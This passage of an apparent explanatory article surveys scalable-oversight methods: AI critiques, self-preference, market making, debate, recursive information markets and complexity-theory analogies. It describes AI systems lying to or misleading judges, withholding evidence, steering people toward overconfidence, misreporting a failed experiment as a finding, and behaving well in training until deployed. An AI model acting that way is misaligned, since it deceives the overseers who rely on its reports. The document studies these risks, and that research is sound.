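Most of the improvement over one person came from having more people work on the question. The last two columns better test whether the extra level helps, and there the advantage was 4 points in mathematics and under 3 points everywhere else. Each set had 64 questions, so one question is worth 1.6 points. A third level, which the researchers tried on two of the sets, had a clearer advantage in English, scoring 67.2% against 63.3% for the best vote of equal effort. In mathematics, it scored 93.8% against 91.2%.

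The results were less encouraging when AI wrote the answers and critiques. The graduates now faced harder questions, on which they did worse alone than the models did:

| Questions and model | Person alone | Judging AI answers | Judging AI critiques | Judging AI critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.8% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 43.8% | 68.8% | 70.3% | 65.6% |
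| English, Qwen2.5-7B | 34.4% | 59.4% | 67.2% | 64.1% |

Seeing the AI's answers made the biggest difference, and critiques of those answers added between 2 and 8 points. Adding critiques of critiques lowered accuracy in all three cases. In the last row, people who read the model's critiques of critiques were slightly less accurate than those critiques were on their own. Wen, Lou and colleagues also found that AI systems were notably weak at higher-order criticism, which may explain the drop. Judging a critique of a critique may well be easier than judging the original answer, but it doesn't help if the critic has misunderstood the dispute.

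### Does a model overlook its own mistakes?

A model that critiques its own work may miss a mistake for the same reason it made it, depending on the kind of mistake. A model that knows what Minecraft is but left it out of a summary may notice the omission on a second reading, while a model that has never heard of Minecraft will miss the point again.

Saunders and colleagues expect self-critique to catch at least some mistakes, because recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Their measurements support this, since C was generally higher than G when the model could do the task. CriticGPT also found bugs in code written by ChatGPT, which had started from the same model. But a person had already caught the natural bugs in that test, so it could not reveal mistakes that everyone involved had missed.

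Tang and colleagues tested their critic on different sources of solutions, scoring how often it ended up with a correct answer after critiquing and, if necessary, correcting the solution:

| Solutions to critique | Qwen2.5-72B before training | After training | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately incorrect | 39.7% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Half correct, half incorrect | 57.7% | 62.1% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B's own | 61.7% | 62.9% | 65.8% |

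Training nearly closed the gap with o1-mini on deliberately incorrect solutions, but closed less than a third of the gap on the model's own solutions. This is consistent with a model having more trouble detecting its own mistakes, but it is not conclusive, because many of the model's own solutions were already correct and left little for a critic to fix. Even o1-mini, a different and stronger model, was only about 4 points better on them.

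A model may also favour its own work, even when it could recognise the flaws in it. Researchers call this self-preference. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that more advanced ones were no less biased towards their own output, and sometimes more so.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test of the same kind, in which GPT-6 Astra misread its own mistake. It ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on their output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If the same model had reviewed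 the report, it might well have checked the figures and approved them, because the figures were accurate and only the explanation was wrong. However, this is a single case, and nobody had asked the model for a critique.

A critic may also need to look beyond what the other model presents. In an example from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens such files and inspects them as a client would, but still concludes that human judges are necessary.

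Self-preference does more damage when it makes a critic leave out flaws than when it makes the critic say something false, because a person can check a written critique but not one the model never wrote. If a critic is lenient with its own work, the reviewer sees a few minor complaints and may take them for a complete list. The contractors who worked with CriticGPT deleted comments more often than they added them, so they would have been unlikely to supply the missing ones.

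Using a different model as the critic would remove the critic's incentive to favour its own work, but two models trained on similar text may share misconceptions. Developers could measure favouritism by planting the same bugs in a model's own code and in another model's code, then comparing how many the model reports in each. Shared misconceptions are harder to measure this way, because people can only plant bugs they already understand.

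## Market making: predicting what a person will believe after all the arguments

A reviewer who reads a critique does not know what the critic left out. In market making, the arguments continue until no new one would change the reviewer's mind, and people can later get the resulting answer without reading the arguments.

### The procedure

The simplest version in *AI safety via market making* handles only yes-or-no questions. It involves a person H, a market maker M, and a trader, which Hubinger calls Adv. Training on one question has six steps:

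1. M reads the question and predicts the probability that H will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
2. The trader writes an argument that will move M's prediction as far as possible, in either direction.
3. M reads the question again, together with all the arguments so far, and makes a new prediction.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the system reaches a set number of rounds.
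5. H reads all the arguments and states a final probability.
6. M learns to predict that final probability better, and the trader learns to cause larger shifts.

The developers then deploy M and discard the trader. The trader's task changes whenever M learns to anticipate its arguments, so Hubinger doubts that the trader would be useful for anything else.

H judges each question only once. Between rounds, M's prediction stands in for H's reaction, much as a reward model stands in for a human evaluator in RLHF. Hubinger does not define when predictions count as settled. In a trial with two language models and no human judge, Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues stopped when the last three predictions were within 0.2 of each other, or after ten predictions (*From Competition to Coordination*, 2025).

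### The two losses

Call M's prediction in round t p_t, and H's final probability p\*. M's loss for that round is the cross-entropy between the two:

−p\* log(p_t) − (1 − p\*) log(1 − p_t)

The loss is lowest when p_t equals p\*. Training compares every prediction with the same p\*, including the one M made before it received any arguments. M therefore learns to predict at the start what H would believe at the end. If H would still be wrong after reading all the arguments, M learns to give the wrong answer.

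The trader's loss is the negative size of the shift that its argument causes:

−|p_{t+1} − p_t|

A shift from 0.5 to 0.8 gives a loss of −0.3, and so does a shift from 0.5 to 0.2. M makes no prediction after the last argument, so the calculation either uses p\* instead or runs M once more. The trader can also query M while writing an argument, for example to find out how far a draft would move the prediction.

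### A three-round example

Suppose the question is whether a planned tram line will carry 50,000 passengers a day five years after it opens. H's final probability that it will is 0.40. The logarithms are natural.

| Round | M's prediction | The trader's argument | Next prediction | M's loss | Trader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | The passenger forecast counts on a new housing estate, and the builder has pulled out | 0.30 | 0.865 | −0.40 |
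| 2 | 0.30 | Another builder has bought the site and has permission to build | 0.45 | 0.696 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.45 | The permission is for a third fewer homes than the forecast assumed | 0.40 (H's answer) | 0.678 | −0.05 |

M's loss in the first round is −0.40 × log(0.70) − 0.60 × log(0.30), which is 0.143 + 0.722 = 0.865. A prediction of 0.40 would have given 0.673, the lowest loss possible here.

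The trader left the new builder out of its first argument because mentioning it would have made the shift smaller. M did not allow for the omission and dropped to 0.30, which was too low. With more training, M should learn that a one-sided argument is usually answered in the next round, and change its prediction less. If M predicted 0.40 from the start and stayed there, the trader would get no reward for any of these arguments.

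The trader's reward therefore depends on M's forecast of what H will believe in the end, not on what H would believe right after reading the argument. A misleading argument earns a reward only while M fails to predict the reply to it.

### What a stable price means

The method takes its name from prediction markets, where people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens. A "yes" share at 40 cents implies a 40% chance, and a "no" share then costs 60 cents. Hubinger imagines someone with a small budget B who can also do something to change the event's probability, from the market price p to a new value q. The best expected return is

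B × q/p from "yes" shares if q is higher than p, or B × (1 − q)/(1 − p) from "no" shares if q is lower

With $12 and a price of 40 cents, this person can buy 30 "yes" shares and then raise the probability to 60%, making the shares worth $18 on average. Or they can buy 20 "no" shares and lower the probability to 20%, making those worth $16 on average. Either way, a bigger change brings a bigger profit. The trader's loss is based on the same idea but weights upward and downward shifts equally.

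If such people are active in a market and the price still stays at 40 cents, none of them can have a way to move the probability much. The price already reflects everything they might do. In market making, the event is H ending up with a certain belief, and arguments are the ways of changing its probability. A stable prediction then means that no single further argument available to the trader would move it much. Hubinger calls the resulting belief a sort of reflective equilibrium, the view H would hold after considering everything there is to say.

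This kind of manipulation would be a nuisance in a real market, but here it produces the arguments. The comparison is also imperfect because training runs for a limited number of rounds. If M's prediction is still changing when the rounds end, H's answer may depend on which arguments came first.

Paul Christiano (2014) had already described betting on a judge's opinion in *Of arguments and wagers*. Two experts, Alice and Bob, disagree about something that Judy has little time to study. Judy asks them to bet on what she would believe if she heard the whole argument. If one of them refuses, she treats the matter as settled and saves her time. If each is confident enough to risk $200 to win $100, Judy can take both bets and make $100 whoever wins, which pays her for listening.

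Alice and Bob can bet on smaller claims in the same way. If they disagree about the number of trees in North America, they can divide the dispute by country and then by region, until they disagree about a single hill that Judy can check. Market making replaces the bets with predictions from a trained model, so nobody has to find two experts who disagree for each question.

### Paying a liar to change your mind

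While working on the proposal, Hubinger found that it resembled an older one by Katja Grace. In *How to buy a truth from a liar*, Grace considers a client who wants to know whether to follow a plan and can hire an expert they do not trust. The client can check that each piece of evidence is real, but the expert chooses which pieces to show and could probably make a case for either answer.

Grace's solution is to pay the expert every time the client changes their mind within a set period. If the client is about to finish with the wrong answer, the expert can earn one more payment by showing the evidence that corrects it. The expert therefore earns the most by leaving the client with the right answer, though the client may not have seen all the evidence.

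A client could cheat by changing their mind and refusing to admit it. To prevent this, Grace suggests that the client commit to acting or betting on their stated belief if no more evidence arrives before the period ends. The scheme also seems to work for questions about what the client ought to do. The expert does not have to share the client's values, or even understand them, to earn the money.

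According to Hubinger, Christiano eventually decided that Grace's scheme was untenable, because a liar who plans ahead would split the information into tiny pieces. Suppose the client starts out 45% confident in "yes" and changes their answer whenever their confidence crosses 50%. The expert has seven facts. Four would each raise the client's confidence by 10 points, and the other three would each lower it by 10. If the expert presents them all at once, the client's confidence rises to 55% and the expert is paid once. If the expert presents them one at a time, alternating between the two kinds, the client changes their answer seven times and pays for each change.

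### Why both models must be myopic

A trader that plans ahead could spread its arguments over more rounds in the same way. H might then have to answer before seeing all the evidence. A stable prediction would also be weaker evidence that the arguments had run out, because the trader might be holding back a strong one for a later round.

Hubinger's proposal therefore requires a myopic trader, which considers only the shift that its current argument will cause. It gains nothing by waiting, so it should put everything that supports its chosen direction into one message. In the first round of the tram example, it would give every reason to expect few passengers, and in the second, every reason on the other side.

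M has to be myopic too, although it only makes predictions. Its prediction affects what the trader argues, which affects what H believes. M's lowest possible loss is also smaller when H's final belief is extreme. It is 0.673 if H ends at 0.40, but only 0.056 if H ends at 0.99. An M that took its influence into account could therefore lower its loss by steering the exchange towards arguments that make H overconfident. A myopic M would predict the result as if it could not influence the exchange.

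Hubinger does not count this requirement against market making, since he thinks almost any approach needs some form of myopia, including imitative amplification.

### Answers longer than yes or no

M will get some answers wrong, and the user can't tell which ones from a probability alone. Hubinger therefore extends the method to questions with open-ended answers. M assigns a probability to every text that H might write as a final answer, which a language model can do because it already assigns a probability to each successive word. M's loss depends on how well it predicted the text that H writes. The trader does well when M's earlier distribution is a poor prediction of its next one.

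If the question is how a city should improve its transport, M might at first expect H to recommend a tram line. An argument about a cheaper bus network could shift much of M's probability to answers about buses. After training, M can write the kind of answer, with reasons, that H would give after hearing all the arguments.

*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) generalises market making to any decision. Copies of one model take turns giving a person information, and after each message the system records what the person would now choose. At the end, the person uses everything they have learned to estimate how much each message improved that choice. The copy that wrote the message receives this estimate, minus the message's cost, as its reward.

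In their example, a person has to forecast an event that seems 10% likely. One fact raises the estimate to 40%, and another, which puts the first in context, lowers it to 20%. If the reward depended on how useful a message looked when it arrived, a model would do best to reveal only the first fact.

Looking back from 20%, the person can see that 40% was a worse forecast than the original 10%. With a logarithmic score for forecasts, and ignoring the cost of the messages, the copy that revealed only the first fact gets

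0.2 × log(0.4/0.1) + 0.8 × log(0.6/0.9) = −0.047

The copy that added the context gets +0.092. Hubinger's trader receives its reward immediately, so the method relies on M to predict corrections like this one.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh also work out that if every copy plays its best strategy, the first gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, and the rest say nothing. A true point may still go unmade if it would be too hard to defend. The number of copies has to be open-ended, because a fixed group could collude to raise its total reward.

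### Cross-examination and oversight

The trader can also lie. To discourage this, Hubinger borrows cross-examination from a version of debate. Each argument comes with a copy of the trader saved when it wrote the argument. In later rounds, the trader can question the copy to find contradictions, or examine the copy's internal workings for signs that it was lying.

Suppose a lie moves M's prediction from 0.45 to 0.80. If the trader exposes the lie in the next round, the prediction returns to 0.45 and the trader is rewarded for the shift of 0.35. M should eventually learn that lies get exposed and do not affect H's final belief. Its prediction then stays at 0.45 when it reads a lie, so the trader gets no reward for lying. This works only for lies that the trader can detect, and Hubinger hopes it will be able to detect all of them.

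The example gives another reason to want a myopic trader. The same model tells the lie and exposes it, so until M learns to ignore lies, a trader that planned ahead could earn 0.35 twice, first by telling a lie and then by exposing it.

Cross-examination does nothing to keep M honest, even though M is the model people will use. Hubinger therefore adds a term to M's loss based on H's assessment of M, which H makes with M's help. H assesses the trader in the same way. This method is called relaxed adversarial training, and Hubinger also discusses it for amplification. The training questions must include many relevant to these assessments, so that M learns to predict what H would conclude about a model after hearing all the arguments.

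M should become a better assistant as its predictions improve. But H relies on M's help to judge M, so if M has already become deceptive, it could mislead H. Hubinger proposes detecting the first signs of long-range planning and training them away before M becomes deceptive. For this to work, M must be able to help H inspect it before it is capable enough to deceive.

### More than two positions

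Hubinger argues that market making is at least as good as debate at finding what a person would believe on reflection. In a debate on an open-ended question, the judge hears only the best arguments for the two most convincing positions. In the holiday debate between Alaska and Bali, neither debater has a reason to mention that Portugal would suit the traveller better. A trader could bring up Portugal in any round, and would if that moved the prediction most.

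A yes-or-no question has only two answers to defend, so the advantage applies only to open-ended questions. Hubinger said in a comment that he did not hold this view very strongly. A larger set of arguments can also include more bad ones, and in market making, as in debate, false arguments may persuade H more than true ones.

### Checking one step or a whole episode

Hubinger considers market making's biggest advantage over debate to be the type of myopia it needs. Market making needs myopia per step, where a step is one prediction or one argument, while debate needs it per episode, where an episode is one complete debate. A debater has to plan ahead within a debate, because it wins or loses on the whole exchange, but it must not look beyond that debate. If it cared about later debates, it might behave well throughout training so that developers would deploy it, then pursue its own goals.

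An inspector checking a debater has to work out how far ahead it plans and whether it plans past the end of the debate, which Hubinger thinks would be very hard. For market making, the inspector only has to find out whether a model plans over several steps at all, which he expects to be considerably easier.

The difference may be smaller for the trader than for M. M's prediction on a yes-or-no question is a single number, but a good argument can run to several paragraphs, and writing one takes some planning. An inspector would again have to determine how far ahead the trader looks, whether only to the end of its current message or on to its next one.

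Market making also requires developers to make two different models safe, whereas in debate copies of one model can take both sides. Developers could add an independent overseer to debate as well. Hubinger expects that developers could train both M and the trader by fine-tuning existing language models, but says experiments are needed to find out how well this works.

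## Objections to market making, and the tests so far

Most of the published criticism of market making is in the comments under *AI safety via market making*. The longest exchange was between Hubinger and Rohin Shah, who wrote the Alignment Newsletter. Shah liked the simplicity of looking for the point where a person stops changing their mind, but doubted that training would reach that point or that H could settle many hard questions this way.

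### Adding up a list two numbers at a time

Shah argued that debate lets a judge settle much larger questions than market making does, because H only has to tell which of two arguments is better, whereas in market making H has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments. In his example, H has to find the sum of N numbers, and each argument may mention only two numbers and give their sum.

Suppose two debaters claim different totals for a list of 1,024 numbers. They must disagree about the sum of at least one half of the list. They dispute that half, then half of that half, and after ten steps they disagree about a single number, which H can look up. A trader in market making can't take this shortcut. H can't check a claim about the sum of 512 numbers and has no reason to trust the trader, so H would have to see all 1,023 additions.

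With transcripts of the same length, market making would therefore answer fewer questions than debate. Longer transcripts could make up the difference, but training would take more resources.

Hubinger replied that the trader could cite M's own predictions. H would follow a strict rule and listen to only two kinds of argument:

- The sum of a list with one number in it is that number.
- The sum of a longer list is z, because M predicts x for the first half and y for the second half, and x + y = z.

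Suppose that training has succeeded, so that no argument of either kind can move M's predictions. Hubinger shows by induction that M then gives the right sum for every list:

1. For a list with one number, the trader's only possible argument is to point to that number. If M predicted anything else, this argument would move it, so M must already be right.
2. Now assume that M is right about every list with fewer than n numbers. A list of n numbers splits into two shorter lists, so x and y are correct. H can check the addition, which means that the trader can argue only for the correct total. If M predicted any other total, this argument would move it, so M must be right about lists of n numbers too.

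For the list 3, 8, 5, 12, M predicts 11 for the first half and 17 for the second. If M predicted 30 for the whole list, the trader could quote those two sums, H would add them to get 28, and the trader would earn a reward for the shift. Once M has learned this, it predicts 28 immediately. H never has to do more than one addition, even for a list of 1,024 numbers.

The argument works only if the trader can ask M questions other than the one H is judging, and Hubinger changed the procedure in his post to allow this. His *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020) gives a more general proof of what market making could solve in theory.

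His reply makes market making look a lot like iterated amplification, with M answering the smaller questions that copies of the model would answer there. Market making then also shares a weakness of amplification, because H now treats M's predictions as facts, and many of them are wrong early in training. If M predicts 12 for the first half of the list, H will add 12 and 17 and get a total of 29, and M will then train towards 29.

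Another commenter pointed out that such mistakes become more likely as the list grows. For example, if M got each of the 1,023 additions right 99.9% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get them all right only about 36% of the time. Hubinger answered that his proof describes the limit of unlimited training data. The proof therefore doesn't show how much training M would need before its predictions were good enough to cite.

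### When citations run in a circle

Shah's main reply was that the induction works because every claim about a list rests on claims about shorter lists, down to claims that H can check. Without that order, the trader can use false claims to justify each other. For example, it could argue that 8 − 5 = 2 because M predicts that 2 + 5 = 8. If H doubted that prediction, the trader could support it with M's prediction that 8 − 5 = 2. Each step is valid algebra, but both claims are false. H would notice the error with numbers this small, but not if the equations were so long that H could check only whether one followed from the other.

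Something similar could happen with a transport plan. The trader argues that a tram line will be busy because M predicts that a builder will put up 3,000 homes beside it. Asked about the homes, the trader argues that the builder will go ahead because M predicts a busy tram line. Neither question is smaller than the other, so H has no obvious rule for which to settle first.

Hubinger thought that H could in theory insist on smaller and smaller claims for any question a computer could answer. Shah agreed that this was possible in theory but said H would not manage it in practice. He compared the idea to assuming that H could write down a perfect reward for everything H wants.

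A third commenter suggested that H would usually find the orderly argument more convincing. If M predicts that all the numbers except the last add up to 143, and the last is 12, then 143 + 12 = 155 is a more natural argument than one that starts from a longer list and subtracts. H would also know that a partly trained M is more reliable on short lists. Correct answers could then spread from easy questions to hard ones, as they did in the 2018 amplification experiment. But the commenter conceded that this is much less natural outside calculation, where it may be unclear which case is simpler.

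Amplification has the same problem if the helpers can't see why someone is asking. Shah imagined a person who has to work out 100 + 100 and asks a helper for 2 × 100. The helper asks another helper for 100 + 100, who has no helpers left and guesses 150. That guess passes back up the chain as the answer. If everyone keeps rephrasing the question in the same way, adding more helpers only makes the chain longer. Hubinger agreed that amplification also needs questions to become smaller. Otherwise, several sets of answers can each be internally consistent, and whatever part of the training process happens to choose between them can strongly influence the result.

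Shah was less worried about debate, because the whole chain of claims appears in one transcript and the opponent can point out that it is circular. This doesn't work if the circular argument is longer than the debate. Another commenter proposed deducting from a debater's score each time they ask to go deeper into a claim. A debater with a circular argument would then keep losing points without ever reaching anything that H could check.

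Neither side had experimental results, though Hubinger and Shah both said they would like to see some. Shah acknowledged that circles might not matter. There are usually many ways to argue for a true claim, and M would have to make matching mistakes in all of them for the false answer to persist.

### Revealing one coin at a time

Even if H could always reach the right answer eventually, training might not lead M to predict it. In Shah's example, H has to say how many coins in a row of flipped coins came up heads, but can look at only one coin per argument. M and the trader can see them all. H counts the heads seen so far and assumes that half of the remaining coins are heads.

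Suppose there are 1,000 coins, of which 600 are heads, and the exchange lasts ten rounds. If the trader reveals a random coin each time, H will typically see six heads and four tails, and will answer

6 + 990/2 = 501

M's task is to predict what H will say, so its best first prediction is 501, even though it has access to the true number, 600. Each head that the trader reveals then raises the prediction by about 0.4, and each tail lowers it by about 0.6, so the trader receives some reward in every round. M has learned to give a wrong answer despite having the information needed to give the right one.

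More rounds would let H see every coin, but Shah doubted that this would be enough. If M predicted 600 from the start and kept that prediction, the trader would earn nothing. The trader could do better by choosing at random whether to reveal a coin or say nothing. M could not then predict which coins H would see, so its prediction would move whenever a coin appeared. Shah concluded that the state in which M reports the truth and the trader reveals everything would not last.

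Hubinger answered that a trader with this strategy is not myopic in the sense he meant. His trader takes M as it is and picks the argument that will move it furthest now, whereas the trader in Shah's example chooses a habit because of what M will learn to expect from it. Hubinger counted that as looking beyond the present step, and warned that a model that reasons this way could still become deceptive.

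Shah focused on what the training would produce. If M has adapted to random silence, that strategy gives the trader a positive expected reward at each step, so he considered it the better strategy even if the trader's only goal is its reward at each step. He guessed that M would not learn to report the truth even with unlimited data and a perfect learner. But he thought it possible to prove that debaters trained against each other would converge, because one side's gain is the other's loss. He expected imitative amplification to get the coins right as well.

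Hubinger's definition does exclude the strategy, but it does not make the truthful state stable. If M's prediction never changes, the trader earns zero whether it sends a message or stays silent, so a perfectly myopic trader has no reason to keep revealing coins. Once it stops, H ends up with a different answer, and M must change its prediction to match. Hubinger acknowledged that a myopic training algorithm avoids rewarding long-range planning but does not guarantee the kind of myopia he wants. He would add oversight to produce it, though he said it was still unknown whether this would work.

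The trader might also mislead H about how it chose its evidence. In another of Shah's examples, the trader tells H that it picked two of 100 numbers at random, that they were 20 and 30, and that the total of all 100 should therefore be about 2,500. In fact it picked two of the largest, and the total is about 1,000. Hubinger replied that a later argument could undo the damage, for instance by citing M's own prediction that H should not be convinced by the claim. M would learn to predict the correction, and the trick would stop working. His reply again assumes that M's predictions about arguments are right and that H has good reason to trust them.

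### A settled belief can still be false

A person can stop changing their mind without having found the truth. In the same comments, Ofer described an extreme case in which the trader's first message persuades H to give a particular answer and ignore everything that follows. M learns to predict that answer, and its prediction stays stable because no later correction can change H's answer. Ofer noted that debate seems to have the same problem.

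People may also need much longer to settle a question than training allows. Wei Dai gave the example of asking an educated person in 1690 whether liberal democracy is a good idea. People have argued about it for centuries and are still confused about parts of it, such as whether it is rational to vote. If training always stopped after a fixed number of rounds, M would learn to predict whatever H believed at that point, which might depend mostly on H's background and psychology. Stopping early would do less harm if H stayed uncertain until the arguments ran out, but Dai thought most people would find that hard.

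Hubinger said he would stop each exchange when the predictions settled, instead of after a set number of rounds. Dai then asked about questions that take longer to settle than any in the training data, and Hubinger replied that nobody knew enough about neural networks to say what M would do with them. He guessed that if developers simply scaled up the methods of the time, M would become deceptive and try to trick the user. If it was not deceptive, he expected it to pursue some odd substitute for the intended goal.

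Dai was thinking of urgent decisions, such as whether to join a new system of government run partly by AI. People would most want advice in these cases and would have the least time to discover that M was guessing. Hubinger did not claim to have solved this problem. He presented market making as a good target and left open how to make a model reach it.

### Playing the roles without training

Researchers have done much less experimental work on market making than on debate. Cameron Holmes, in *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024), built a small version for a course on AI alignment. Holmes's notebook showed that language models with publicly available weights could play both roles, making predictions and writing arguments to change them. It left out reinforcement learning and weight updates, so neither model learned from the exchange, and Holmes says the project did not evaluate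 whether market making is effective.

Gho and colleagues ran the exchange on a larger scale in 2025, with 16 models from the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. M first stated a claim, its reasoning and a prediction between 0 and 1. A second copy of the same model, acting as the trader, read these and wrote one sentence to move the prediction as far as possible in either direction. M then made a new prediction, and the exchange could repeat until M had made ten predictions in all.

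The questions came from five sets with known answers. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, Scruples about everyday dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 about general knowledge. The other two sets come from ETHICS, a collection of moral questions, and cover basic moral intuitions and justice. The table gives the average change in accuracy between M's first prediction and its last, in percentage points:

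| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS, intuitions | ETHICS, justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

The paper prints −1.00 for the GPT models on justice, but the results it lists for the five models average −0.3.

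Results varied widely around these averages. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 20 points on justice, while the largest Qwen model gained less than half a point. Most of the Llama family's gain on TruthfulQA came from its 70-billion-parameter model, which improved by 17 points; the other three improved by an average of 1. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and question set, by at most 3.5 points. The larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

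Gho and colleagues suggest that medium-sized models benefit most because they are capable enough to use an argument and uncertain enough to change their answers. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model fits this explanation well, with gains of 11 to 18 points on every set. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model and the largest Qwen model don't fit it, and the latter gained more on Scruples than any smaller Qwen model.

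The paper also reports that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate, but it gives no table of results for this comparison. Its conclusion is more cautious, stating that market making did at least as well as debate in overall accuracy, although debate produced larger gains in some settings. Without the figures, readers can't tell how often market making was more accurate or whether both methods had the same number of calls to the model.

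The gains may have little to do with the trader. M had up to nine chances to reconsider, and Gho and colleagues compared its last answer only with its first. A fairer baseline would have let M reconsider the same number of times without any arguments, or with arguments from a model that wasn't instructed to change M's prediction.

The experiment also left out most of what makes market making a method of oversight. No person read the arguments, so M had no human belief to predict. Instead, M answered the question itself, and the researchers checked its answer against the key. Because they trained neither model, M couldn't learn that a one-sided argument usually gets a reply, and the trader got no reward for a large shift. The results therefore can't show whether the trader would learn to hold back coins, or whether M's predictions would settle on the truth after training.

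Using one model for both roles also made the exchange less adversarial, because the trader had no information that M lacked. The trader was also instructed not to make up information. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed good faith on both sides and have not tested the method against deceptive arguments. They do show that untrained models improve more often than they get worse when given arguments by a copy of themselves, at least on yes-or-no questions.

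### Rewarding arguments for better decisions

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh proposed rewarding each message according to how much it turns out to have improved the person's decision, and this reward can be written as a formula.

Let a₀ be the option the person would choose at the start, and aₙ the option they would choose after reading the first n messages. U(a) is how good option a really is for the person, and cₙ is the cost of message n. The copy of the model that wrote message n receives

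Rₙ = E[U(aₙ) − U(aₙ₋₁) | all messages] − cₙ

E is the person's best estimate after reading everything. A message that doesn't change the decision gets no reward and still incurs a penalty.

Their result that only the first copy speaks describes an equilibrium in which every copy makes its best move at every point in the exchange, including points it never reaches. They work backwards from the end of the exchange, assuming that a copy speaks only if it expects to come out ahead after all the replies.

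If an addition to the first message looks profitable, there must be a further message that makes that addition a bad move. If several first messages meet this condition, the first copy sends the one that looks most valuable to a person who has read only that message. That message may not be the one that would look best to someone who knew everything the model knows.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an example in which the equilibrium goes wrong. Suppose a city has to choose between plan A and plan B. Plan B is better, but at the start the person prefers plan A. The better plan is worth 1 and the worse one 0. The model could send three messages:

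- The first gives a good reason to prefer plan B.
- The second seems to refute the first, and the person goes back to plan A.
- The third shows what is wrong with the second, and the person returns to plan B.

The first two cost almost nothing, while the third costs 100, perhaps because it takes a great deal of time to follow. Leaving out the tiny costs, the rewards are:

| Messages sent | Person's choice | First copy | Second copy | Third copy |
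|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plan A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | Plan B | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| First and second | Plan A | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| All three | Plan B | +1 | −1 | −99 |

The third copy would lose 99 by speaking, so it stays silent. The second copy can therefore safely send its misleading refutation and earn 1. The first copy predicts this and says nothing, because it would lose 1 by speaking. The person never hears the true and easily stated reason to prefer plan B, so the city builds plan A.

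Spending 100 to gain 1 would not be worthwhile, but the same thing would happen if plan B were worth 99 more than plan A. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove, but have not yet proved, that the loss can never exceed the cost of defending the right answer. Even with such a proof, the guarantee would be weakest for claims that are easy to attack and laborious to defend, such as the sum of a long list when H can add only two numbers at a time and has no trustworthy predictions to cite.

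The analysis also assumes a person who always draws the correct conclusion from the messages they have read. The human evaluators in the RLHF study by Wen, Zhong and colleagues fell far short of this. A person who misjudges the exchange at the end will reward the wrong copies. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh have built working software for a related market in which people buy information, but have not trained a model with the reward described here.

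## Which questions each method could settle in theory

The dispute over summing a long list raises the wider question of how hard a problem a judge can settle with a given kind of help. Irving and colleagues approached this through complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how the time or memory a computer needs grows with the problem's size. They replaced the human judge with a fast program and asked which problems it could settle with help from debaters of unlimited computing power.

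### A judge as a fast program

A program counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, which means that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. For an input of length 50, a program that needs n² steps takes 2,500, while one that needs 2ⁿ takes about a quadrillion. Three classes of problem matter most here:

- **P** contains the problems that a fast program can solve alone. An example is whether a passenger can get from one station to another on a given rail network.
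- **NP** contains the problems where a fast program can confirm a "yes" once it has the right evidence. An example is whether some round trip visits every station exactly once. Finding such a trip can take exponential time with known methods, but checking a proposed one is quick.
- **PSPACE** contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. An example is whether the first player can force a win in Go with a limit on the number of moves. The program can work through every possible game, reusing the same memory.

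Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that each class is larger than the one before, but nobody has proved it.

### Each level of help adds a quantifier

In ordinary human feedback, a model proposes an answer x and the judge checks it. The judge can therefore settle questions of the form "is there an x that passes the check?", which is the form of problems in NP.

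Leike and colleagues describe the next level for recursive reward modelling, in which agent A2 proposes x, such as a transport plan, and A1 responds with assistance y, such as an objection. The user then judges the plan with the help of y. If A1 always finds the strongest objection, a plan that survives it would survive all the others, so the user needs to hear only one objection to tell whether some plan survives them all.

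In the table, q is the question and H is the judge's check:

| Help for the judge | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One model proposes x | There is an x such that H(q, x) | NP |
| Another model responds with y | There is an x such that for every y, H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| n turns in all | There is an x such that for every y there is a z ..., with n alternations | ΣₙP |
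| As many turns as the question needs, up to a polynomial number | The same pattern, with no fixed number of alternations | PSPACE |

Self-critique with one round of critiques corresponds to Σ₂P. The judge can miss a mistake in a critique, and a further turn lets a model point it out.

Leike and colleagues use the analogy to support their assumption that evaluating is easier than producing, since P and NP are widely believed to differ. That support is limited, because the belief concerns the hardest cases of certain mathematical problems and not the work people want AI to do. They also conclude that recursive reward modelling could cover a very general range of tasks, since nearly every formal statement that interests mathematicians needs only finitely many alternations. But those statements often range over infinitely many objects, whereas the judge in the analogy can handle only x's and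 y's short enough to read.

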